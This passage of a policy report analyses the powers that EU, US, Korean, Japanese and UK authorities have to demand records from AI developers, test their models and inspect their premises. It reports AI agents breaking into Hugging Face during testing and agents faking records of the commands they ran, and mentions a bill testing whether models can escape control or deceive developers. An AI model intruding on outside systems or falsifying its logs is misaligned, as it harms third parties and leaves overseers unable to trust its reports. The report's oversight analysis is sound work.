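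Developers may send reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high standard makes it difficult for a developer to delay a test by objecting to each expert the Commission appoints.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators whom developers involve under Article 55. It presented the proposal to 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, evaluators should have expertise in the particular risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission could use the same scores when it chooses its own experts, but it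 has not said that it will.

To protect the weights, testers could run and retrain the model inside the developer's own data centre, since the regulation refers to "access to model weights" and does not require the developer to send a copy. This would avoid the risk of a second copy, but the developer would control the machines, and the testers would have to trust that it had switched off any logs that could record their questions. Testing in the Commission's own environment would protect the questions better but put the weights at greater risk. The choice is difficult for a test of biological knowledge, because the questions themselves may be sensitive.

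### Whether the Commission has tested a model

There is no public evidence that the Commission has opened an Article 92 evaluation. In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen mentioned investigations only as a possible next step, according to ECO. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, for which the panel had suggested questions. The panel's experts were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations. Mätzler, writing on 2 December, also presented the information requests as the start of enforcement.

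The October press reports of an investigation, such as the one Constantin relays, also described requests for information rather than a test.

The European Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, because Article 92 requires it to consult the Board and inform the developer but does not require it to inform the public. The Commission's implementing regulation also allows it to use its powers over general-purpose models before it opens formal proceedings, so the absence of proceedings is weak evidence that no evaluation has begun.

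ENISA's test of Mythos 5 is the closest known example, and it depended on Anthropic's consent. After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give the agency access. They then argued for months about the type and extent of that access, and White House restrictions on foreign use of the model caused further delay. An Article 92 decision could have settled the type and extent of access and set a deadline, but it could not by itself have removed the American restrictions.

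The AI Office's next planned step is an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work with a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the European Commission asks whether these evaluators should see incident records and models used only inside the company, and whether they should be told in advance about new training methods. It also asks how long their access should last and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay their findings. Evaluators who stayed for months could follow a model from one version to the next, which is impossible with a single test. The Commission does not say in the call whether it would use Article 92 to require developers to admit such evaluators.

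## Subpoenas and special reports under general US law

No US statute lets federal officials order a test of a general-purpose AI model, a power that Article 92 gives officials in the EU. But American authorities have long had broad powers to investigate companies in any industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. State attorneys general and congressional committees have similar powers.

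In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the FTC and at least two states used their legal powers to demand information from the company. Members of Congress sent questions by letter, which a company may ignore.

### Special reports and investigative demands

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order a company to write a "special report" that answers the agency's questions, under oath if the FTC requires it. The FTC does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It uses these orders mainly to study industries, although it noted when announcing its 2024 study of AI investments that the findings can inform later action. If the FTC wanted to study the weapons tests that developers run on their models, it could ask every leading developer how many attempts its staff made and on which version of the model, then compare the answers, although the companies would still write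 those answers themselves.

A civil investigative demand is a type of subpoena that the FTC uses to investigate possible violations. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate. It can require documents, physical objects, written answers, oral testimony or any combination of these. The FTC could therefore read the logs of a weapons test and then question the engineer who ran it.

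A company that hands over documents must also swear that it has produced everything the demand covers. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not require this. If the company left out a log that was later found, the person who signed would have to explain why the sworn statement was false.

The FTC needs a court to force a company to comply with a 6(b) order or a civil investigative demand. If a company ignores a 6(b) order, the FTC sends it a notice of default, and a daily penalty begins 30 days later. The US Attorney General can also ask a federal court, at the FTC's request, to order the company to file the report. A company that objects to a civil investigative demand can first petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC asks a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Refusing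 a demand carries no penalty until the court has ruled, so a determined company could probably delay the investigation by months.

### How a safety claim can break consumer law

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency has already applied this rule to AI. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of gender and racial bias.

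Investigators can check similar claims in a developer's published safety framework. If the developer promises a certain number of attempts at a weapons test and its logs record fewer, the FTC can point to a specific false statement. California law requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid this risk by publishing nothing, though they can still be vague.

The rule also covers half-truths. In the opening case, a developer might truthfully announce that its model gave no useful help with a biological weapon, but omit that staff tested only a version trained to refuse. The FTC could argue that the omission misled customers about what the model can do.

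The developer could reasonably argue that the claim may not have affected anyone's decision, because few people read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers, but a company can contest this. The FTC would have a stronger case if a bank or hospital had studied the framework before choosing a supplier. Confidential summaries sent to a state office are harder to challenge under this rule, because no customer has seen them.

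The ban on deceptive practices fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because Hugging Face was not harmed by believing something OpenAI had told it. The ban on unfair practices may fit better. It covers conduct that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. The FTC would have to show that the attack injured, or was likely to injure, consumers and not only another company.

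### The FTC's inquiries into AI companies

The FTC first used section 6(b) on frontier developers in January 2024. It sent compulsory orders to Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). The companies had 45 days to provide their partnership agreements and explain, for example, how the partnerships affected product releases. The questions concerned competition, and the FTC published a staff report on the answers a year later.

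In September 2025 the FTC used the same power to ask about safety. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions.

The 2026 inquiry is a law enforcement investigation. The FTC opened it in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an official said the investigation concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

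On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). They covered four kinds of document:

- records of safety incidents;
- safeguards;
- marketing materials;
- privacy policies.

The combination of incident records and marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

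On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. A spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not confirm whether OpenAI was one of those companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* had earlier cited a source who expected the FTC to question top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic.

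The inquiry also includes METR, a non-profit research group that examined the Hugging Face attack, and the FTC plans to send demands to other outside organisations. An evaluator's notes could be valuable because the developer does not control them. If OpenAI had refused METR access to something, METR's messages might show it. However, the notes can only cover what METR was able to see.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and not acted on their own. If he is right, a developer could not easily excuse harm by saying its model was unpredictable. According to Infobae, Ferguson also co-chairs a task force, created by President Trump, that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. It is unclear what the task force could do to a company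 that disobeyed.

By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can use their general investigative powers to obtain some of the information that their states' AI laws don't entitle them to. California's SB 53 gives no official a right to unredacted safety documents, but the state's Government Code lets the Attorney General send written questions and subpoena documents, objects and testimony before filing a lawsuit. He could demand the redacted passages of a safety framework or the raw outputs of a weapons-related model test. If a company refuses, he can ask a state court to order compliance and punish disobedience as contempt.

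New York's Attorney General has comparable powers under the General Business Law, which covers deceptive practices, and the Executive Law, which covers repeated fraud or illegality. These powers do not depend on the RAISE Act, so the Attorney General can still subpoena an unredacted framework despite the amendments to that Act. New York does not appear to have announced a subpoena over the summer's incidents.

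Alabama was the first to act. In August it joined 14 other states with Republican attorneys general in a letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. On 24 August it issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law for safety protocols, records of the models' behaviour and an account of the damage, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. The preservation letter was a sensible first step, because the company might otherwise have deleted the logs in the ordinary course of business before the subpoena arrived.

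California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September. On 1 October, his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Bonta wants to know whether OpenAI is legally accountable for failing to prevent its models from carrying out attacks, including during testing. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

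Other states have gone to court, mostly over different harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company knows ChatGPT is not safe for minors. Eight states filed a consumer protection suit on 14 October that also concerns minors. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has since asked for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted it, Florida would secure that oversight through a consumer case, although its legislature has passed no law requiring it.

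### Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack with a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. He asked 16 questions and requested documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of rogue behaviour, and about every incident in the company's history in which an agent had broken into a test environment or an outside system.

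A letter from a committee chair is only a request. House members had earlier asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company sent some of the logs a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Greg Casar, one of the members pressing OpenAI, is a Democrat, and his party was in the minority and could not issue subpoenas.

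A Senate committee or subcommittee can follow a letter with a subpoena, which is binding. Congress has three ways to enforce one:

1. The full chamber can refer the refusal to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution, but in practice prosecutors decide whether to bring the case.
2. The Senate can vote to have its own lawyers ask a federal court to order compliance. The House can also authorise a lawsuit.
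3. Either chamber can detain the person itself, a power that neither has used since the 1930s.

A civil lawsuit is probably Congress's most useful way to enforce a subpoena against an AI company, because it does not depend on prosecutors who answer to the president. But lawsuits are slow, and a House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends.

Subpoenas may become more likely after the elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats will take over the committees in January, and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on their list of subjects to investigate. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so a Democrat will decide whether to continue his inquiry.

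### Whether these powers reach the model

General investigative powers let an authority decide which records and witnesses it wants. It can obtain raw test outputs and internal messages, but these powers do not clearly provide access to the model. If a company refuses, the authority depends on the courts, which can compel the company to comply.

Records alone may not establish what happened in an incident such as the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked a record of the commands they had run. METR described this faking as small-scale, but it means that a company could honestly hand over every log and some entries would still be false. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, but Hawley complained that they could not question the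 internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

An investigator who wanted that model could argue that the FTC Act, read broadly, lets the FTC demand a copy of the model's weights, because the Act defines documents to include data stored in any medium. The developer would reply that a right to inspect and copy documents does not include a right to run a product. Even if the FTC won, it would need computers and specialists to test the model.

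The FTC could also use a 6(b) order to make the company run the agency's own test and report every output. Officials would control the questions, but the company would choose the machine that runs the test and could substitute a more cautious version of the model.

A lawsuit offers a clearer route to inspecting a model. Under the federal rules for civil cases, each side can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information and physical objects, and many states have similar rules. A state suing OpenAI could therefore ask a judge for access to the model, if testing it were relevant to the state's claims. The judge would balance the request against the cost and the risk to the model's weights. But the state must already have enough evidence to sue, so a lawsuit would do little to uncover a danger that nobody suspects.

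A settlement could provide longer access. The FTC often requires companies that have mishandled personal data to accept independent assessments for 20 years. It could seek similar assessments of a developer that had misled customers about safety, but only after an investigation had found a problem.

### Bills for compulsory testing

In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the government direct access to AI models. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide the code, training data, weights and training details. Teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would test whether a model could escape control, be used as a weapon or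 deceive its developer.

For the initial weapons test, this power would be stronger than any in current US law. Officials could test the weights themselves without first finding the developer's documents insufficient. The duty to take part also covers a company that has started a training run, so it seems to apply before release. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

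Under the bill, however, a developer that cooperated fully could legally release a model that had failed every test. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and recommend permanent rules to Congress. The bill lacks detailed rules on how officials must protect the weights they collect, which is a serious omission.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal, citing the summer's attacks, pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

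The main House proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), relies on private verifiers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, developing it from the "Great American AI Act" draft. It would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifiers would have access to unredacted material, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

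Auditors in Illinois examine only compliance, but these verifiers would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet that standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give it a reason to be strict even though the developer hires it.

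The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The department would need expert staff to use this power well, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bill on that point. The bill first mentions the official who would run the scheme, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, in its list of definitions.

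The original bill would have barred states from setting their own requirements for audits, transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without him.

Senators have made less progress. A September draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month. Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed that NIST lead a process to test and verify models. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner around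 1 October, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

The new majorities make it easier to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but not necessarily to pass laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Trump, who called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, could veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

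## Entering premises and examining records

Officials who enter a company's premises can search its files themselves, whereas a subpoena relies on the company to do the searching. They can also question staff and see how the company works from day to day. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows such visits in the United States, but no agency appears to have used it to enter an AI developer's offices.

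The European Commission can inspect the premises of companies that make certain AI systems, such as chatbots, but not to enforce the rules on the models inside them. South Korean law lets officials enter AI companies' offices but sets very small fines. The UK's online safety regulator has stronger powers than either, but only over some AI services.

### What a visit can show

Suppose a developer declares that it trained its latest model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold for systemic risk. An inspector who walks through the data centre will learn little from looking at the machines, because they look the same whatever they are computing. The log of the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips, is more useful. It typically lists each job, the number of chips and the running time. If the log shows a job that ran on 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform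 10^15 operations per second but worked at 40% of that speed, the total is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

This is about eight times the declared figure. The inspector can also count the chips and compare the log with the electricity bills, which come from an outside supplier.

A visit can also show who can access the model weights. A security policy might limit access to 50 named people, while the access-control system lists 400 accounts. An inspector can ask an engineer who is not on the approved list to log in and try to open the files. If asked in writing, the company would probably describe the policy, and the person answering might not know that staff ignore the policy.

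Original logs contain information that copies may lose, such as when someone created or changed a file. They are also stored with other records. In the opening case, the folder with the June weapons test might contain three earlier runs with worse results, which a demand for "the June test" would not cover. Drafts can be just as useful. The law firm Orrick (2024) says the Commission attaches great importance to drafts in competition cases because it believes they can reveal a company's "true intentions".

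Finally, inspectors can speak to staff without their managers present. If they ask two engineers separately how many attempts the weapons test included, the engineers have less chance to agree on an answer beforehand. A lawyer may still sit in, and an employee who fears for their job may say little.

Powers to enter premises and examine records do not help if the company never recorded the fact in question or keeps the record in another country. Many developers rent their machines, so the data centre may belong to a cloud company that the inspection order does not name. An official who cannot read a scheduler log will have to ask the company's staff to explain it.

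### Whether the Commission may enter a model developer's offices

The AI Act does not let the Commission enter a developer's premises to check compliance with the duties for general-purpose models. Article 91 covers information, and Article 92 covers access to the model. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 92, which includes the July 2026 amendments, does not mention premises. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also published by the Commission, does not list entry to premises either. Christoph also found no right of entry when he analysed the AI Office's powers in May.

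EU lawmakers normally spell out a right to enter premises, which counts against the argument that one is implied because officials can hardly supervise a company's security without seeing it. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for competition cases, lets Commission officials enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar power over very large online platforms and search engines. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* covers their premises, land and means of transport, and lets officials question any representative or member of staff. Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, also expressly grants a right of entry, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20*.

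Lawmakers knew of these examples when they wrote the AI Act. Orrick noted the difference in April 2024, before the Act was in force, writing that the Commission could not directly interview people or conduct inspections unless it was acting as a market-surveillance authority. When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they set out an entry power in detail, but only for AI systems. A court would probably find it hard to read the same power into the articles on models.

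Outsiders could still enter a developer's premises under Article 92. The Commission may demand remote access to the hosting infrastructure, but its testers might have to work on site if the developer will not let the weights leave. They would be there only to test the model, and could not open other files or make an engineer answer questions. The developer would also know in advance when they were coming, because the request must set a period for providing access.

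### The separate rules for AI systems

Market-surveillance authorities have long inspected goods such as toys and machinery. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), they will check AI systems once these are on the market by requesting documents and evaluating the systems, and will impose fines where needed. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lets them make unannounced visits and enter any premises a company uses for its business, to identify breaches and obtain evidence.

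Article 74 of the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems by treating each system as a product. A model that a company has not built into a system does not count as a product. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. Authorities can access source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 74*, annotated copy). Most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, so authorities will have little use for these provisions before then.

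Regulation 2019/1020 also lets authorities obtain samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An official could therefore subscribe to a chatbot under a false name and test it as an ordinary customer, and the developer would have no reason to give that account a more cautious version.

National authorities usually hold these powers. For example, a national inspector could enter the offices of a company that sells recruitment software built on OpenAI's model, but the inspection would not extend to OpenAI's offices. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the Office 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The article does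 not give either authority a right to enter the model developer's premises.

### What the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office

The AI Office acts as the market-surveillance authority for systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. The original Act gave the Office this role, which Orrick read in 2024 as including site inspections. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, made the Office solely responsible for such systems, with exceptions that include systems for critical infrastructure and some systems provided by police, border authorities and banks.

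The Omnibus also added Article 75a, which sets out the inspection power in full. Under the text in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI Office officials may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU;
- examine books, data and other material on any medium, and take copies;
- ask staff or representatives for oral or written explanations, and record the answers;
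- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The Office can inspect the company without warning, but must tell it the purpose of the inspection at the time. The Office must also notify the company when it opens a formal investigation, which would alert the company, but Article 75a allows inspections before then. If the company obstructs the officials, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. Some countries also require a judge's permission.

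To make a visit more useful, the Office can order a company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance, which can stop staff from deleting logs before inspectors arrive. It can also order the company to give access to its systems and explain them.

The Office has few staff for such work, but it can appoint outside experts and ask national authorities to inspect on its behalf. When it finds a breach, it can make the company pay the full cost of supervising it.

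The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the inspection powers among the Office's new enforcement tools. These powers and the older laws together give the Commission the following rights.

| Law | Whom it covers | Right to enter | Right to question staff on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 20 | Any company, in competition cases | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 69 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes | Yes |
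| AI Act, Article 75a | Companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | No | No |

The words "within the EU" may limit what officials can obtain from American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and their European offices may hold few of the original test records. Mistral is much more exposed because its headquarters are in Paris. However, Article 75a covers data "irrespective of the medium", so officials in a Dublin office might demand files that staff there can open from their desks, even if the files are stored on a server in California.

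A dispute under the EU's foreign subsidies rules gives some support to that approach. In 2024, the Commission inspected the European offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for staff emails stored on servers in China. The President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the inspection, although that was only an interim ruling.

### Whether the inspection of a system can reach the model

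Mondaq's commentary treats AI systems and models separately, with inspections and interviews for systems, and information requests and evaluations for models. Inspecting a system might still seem to give indirect access to the model when the same company makes both, as with ChatGPT. The same engineers may work on both, and they probably keep the records on the same servers.

The duty to test for systemic risks comes from Article 55, which applies to models. The duties for an ordinary chatbot include telling people that they are dealing with a machine and marking the images it generates as artificial. An inspection decision about those duties would give officials no good reason to search for a model's biological weapons tests.

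A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 gives inspectors of AI systems more reason to examine the underlying model. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company can break the ban without intending to produce such material, if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus's recitals, which explain the purpose of its provisions, give data cleaning and refusal training as examples of safeguards, and both are usually part of training the model. An inspector checking an image generator could therefore need the model's training records and refusal tests, and could question the people who ran them.

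Officials might then come across the weapons test in a neighbouring folder. Under Article 75a, they may use the information they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation". That phrase covers the whole AI Act, including its rules on models, so the Office could argue that it may use the test. The company could answer that Article 75a gives the Office these powers only for its work on systems, and that using them to enforce the rules on models would get around the limits in Articles 91 and 92. The recitals support the company's argument by analogy, because they forbid the Office to use a related general power to avoid the limits on its inspection power. However, that passage concerns market-surveillance powers, not the rules on models.

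Competition law suggests what limits a court might set on inspections. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may use documents from an inspection only for the purpose stated in its inspection decision. But the Commission may open a new inquiry if it comes across signs of another breach. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the same court annulled two later inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors, before the first inspection, about a suspicion that the first decision did not cover.

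If the courts applied these rulings to the AI Act, the AI Office could not enter an office on the pretext of checking an image generator and then search for the weapons test. If it found worrying results by chance, it could follow them up only through its powers over models, by requesting the files under Article 91 or opening an evaluation of the model.

The Digital Services Act is even less useful. The Commission could inspect Google under that law because Google Search is a designated search engine. But according to the Omnibus's recitals, the authorities may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

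The "similar powers" that *Regulating AI Agents* attributes to the AI Office therefore include the power to enter premises only for systems that developers build on their own models.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives a government ministry a right to enter AI companies' offices. The Act covers a wide range of companies, but its strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other criteria. Companies with such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

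Under Article 40, the ministry can begin a fact-finding investigation when it discovers or suspects a breach of the Act's main duties, or when someone reports one. It then has three steps available:

1. It demands relevant material from the company or has its officials investigate.
2. If necessary, it sends officials to the company's offices or workplaces to examine books, documents and other material.
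3. If it confirms a breach, it orders the company to stop or correct it.

A complaint from an employee or customer may be enough to trigger an inspection. Surprise visits are harder, because South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice. The law makes an exception where notice might lead the company to destroy evidence. The ministry might have to rely on that exception to see test logs before anyone could edit them.

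Under Article 40, officials investigating a suspected breach of the safety duties could look for the records of the weapons test themselves, a power that the EU's model rules lack. The Act does not clearly let them run their own test on the model, so they could establish what the company had found but not whether its test was good enough. Distance would also be a problem, as it is for the AI Office, because an American developer's office in Seoul may hold few technical records. Larger foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent, but the agent is even less likely to hold records such as the scheduler logs of a data centre in Texas.

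The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. As passed, the Act allows fines for failing to give users advance notice that a product uses AI, for failing to appoint a local agent and for disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. It does not list refusing to admit inspectors, so a company that refused might not be fined until it had also ignored an order from the ministry.

The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least a year in which it will not impose fines and plans to open fact-finding investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of people's rights. The right of entry is in force, but the ministry therefore expects to use it rarely before 2027. The government wanted to give companies time to adapt to the new law. That is reasonable for a small firm that labels its images incorrectly, but a large developer whose tests for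 weapons risks are faulty probably needs the leniency less.

### Japan

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government can investigate cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can then give companies guidance and advice. The Act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but it contains no penalty for refusing and no right to enter premises.

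A Japanese ministry could ask the developer in the opening case for its test logs, but could not use this Act to force the company to hand them over. The company might agree because it values its relationship with the government or fears bad publicity. These can be strong reasons, but they are weaker when the logs contain a result that would cause worse publicity than a refusal.

### The UK's Online Safety Act as a stronger design

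The UK has no statute on frontier AI, but its Online Safety Act 2023 shows how a legislature could combine several powers that other countries keep separate. The Act regulates online services and lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, examine how their systems work.

Under section 100, Ofcom can require a company to provide information and to run a test to generate it. Ofcom can watch the test remotely in real time. If it had this power over the model in the opening case, it could write 200 new questions about biological weapons and have the company put them to the model while officials watched. The company couldn't discard a run with bad results, but it could substitute a more cautious version of the model, as it could in a test ordered by the FTC.

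Section 104 lets Ofcom obtain a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert. Ofcom can appoint the expert or require the company to appoint someone Ofcom has named or approved. The company pays, and its staff must give the expert any help the expert reasonably needs. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer picks the auditor and can redact what the state reads.

Ofcom can also enter business premises after giving notice, carry out audits, and require employees to attend interviews. With a warrant, it can enter without the company's cooperation. An official who doubted the live demonstration could therefore visit the offices, find out which version of the model the staff had used, and compare its settings with those of the public product.

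Together, these powers address most of the weaknesses each has alone. The live test lets officials choose the questions, the expert can read technical records that officials may not understand, and the visit helps them find records that the company left out. Ofcom doesn't have to prove a breach before it uses its information powers. A legislature that applied this design to frontier models would still need to add access to the weights and stricter security for officials who handle them.

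Ofcom can use these powers only over services that the Act covers. As enacted, the Act mainly covers services where users can share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot can fall under the Act if users share its output on a social network, if it searches several websites, or if it generates pornography. The original Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks privately with one user and does none of these things.

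Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how awkward this boundary is. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok on X to create sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate X because its users share content, but it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of how the Act applied to chatbots. In February ministers announced plans to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

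Even that change would not make Ofcom a regulator of frontier models, because its task is to protect users from illegal and harmful content. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, assesses whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon. It has far more expertise in such tests than Ofcom, but it has no statutory right to demand a model or enter a developer's offices, so it depends on agreements with the companies.

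## What a refusal or a false statement costs

Officials know when a company refuses to hand over the test logs they asked for, but a false answer looks like any other until someone gives them a reason to doubt it. Deterring refusals therefore depends mainly on the size of the fine, while deterring false answers depends at least as much on the chance of getting caught.

### How officials come to doubt a report

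In the opening case, the engineers who ran the weapons test are most likely to know that the developer misreported it. California's SB 53 makes it somewhat safer for them to report this. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, companies must offer an anonymous reporting process, send monthly status updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, the court can make the employer prove its case and issue a temporary order quickly. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

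If directors hear at a quarterly briefing that a published result is wrong, the company will also find it hard to argue that it kept repeating the result in good faith.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer, which probably includes contractors and outside testers. Whistleblowers can attach documents, and officials can send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Officials cannot compel an engineer to answer questions about a model, but they could use the inbox to ask a willing one how many runs came before the June test. eucrim, a publication on European criminal law, reports that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to give feedback on what it has done.

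The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, but only for reports made since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The Directive works through member states' laws, so an engineer in San Francisco probably gains little from it and has to rely on staying anonymous. Staying anonymous is difficult if the engineer's report includes a log that only a few people could open.

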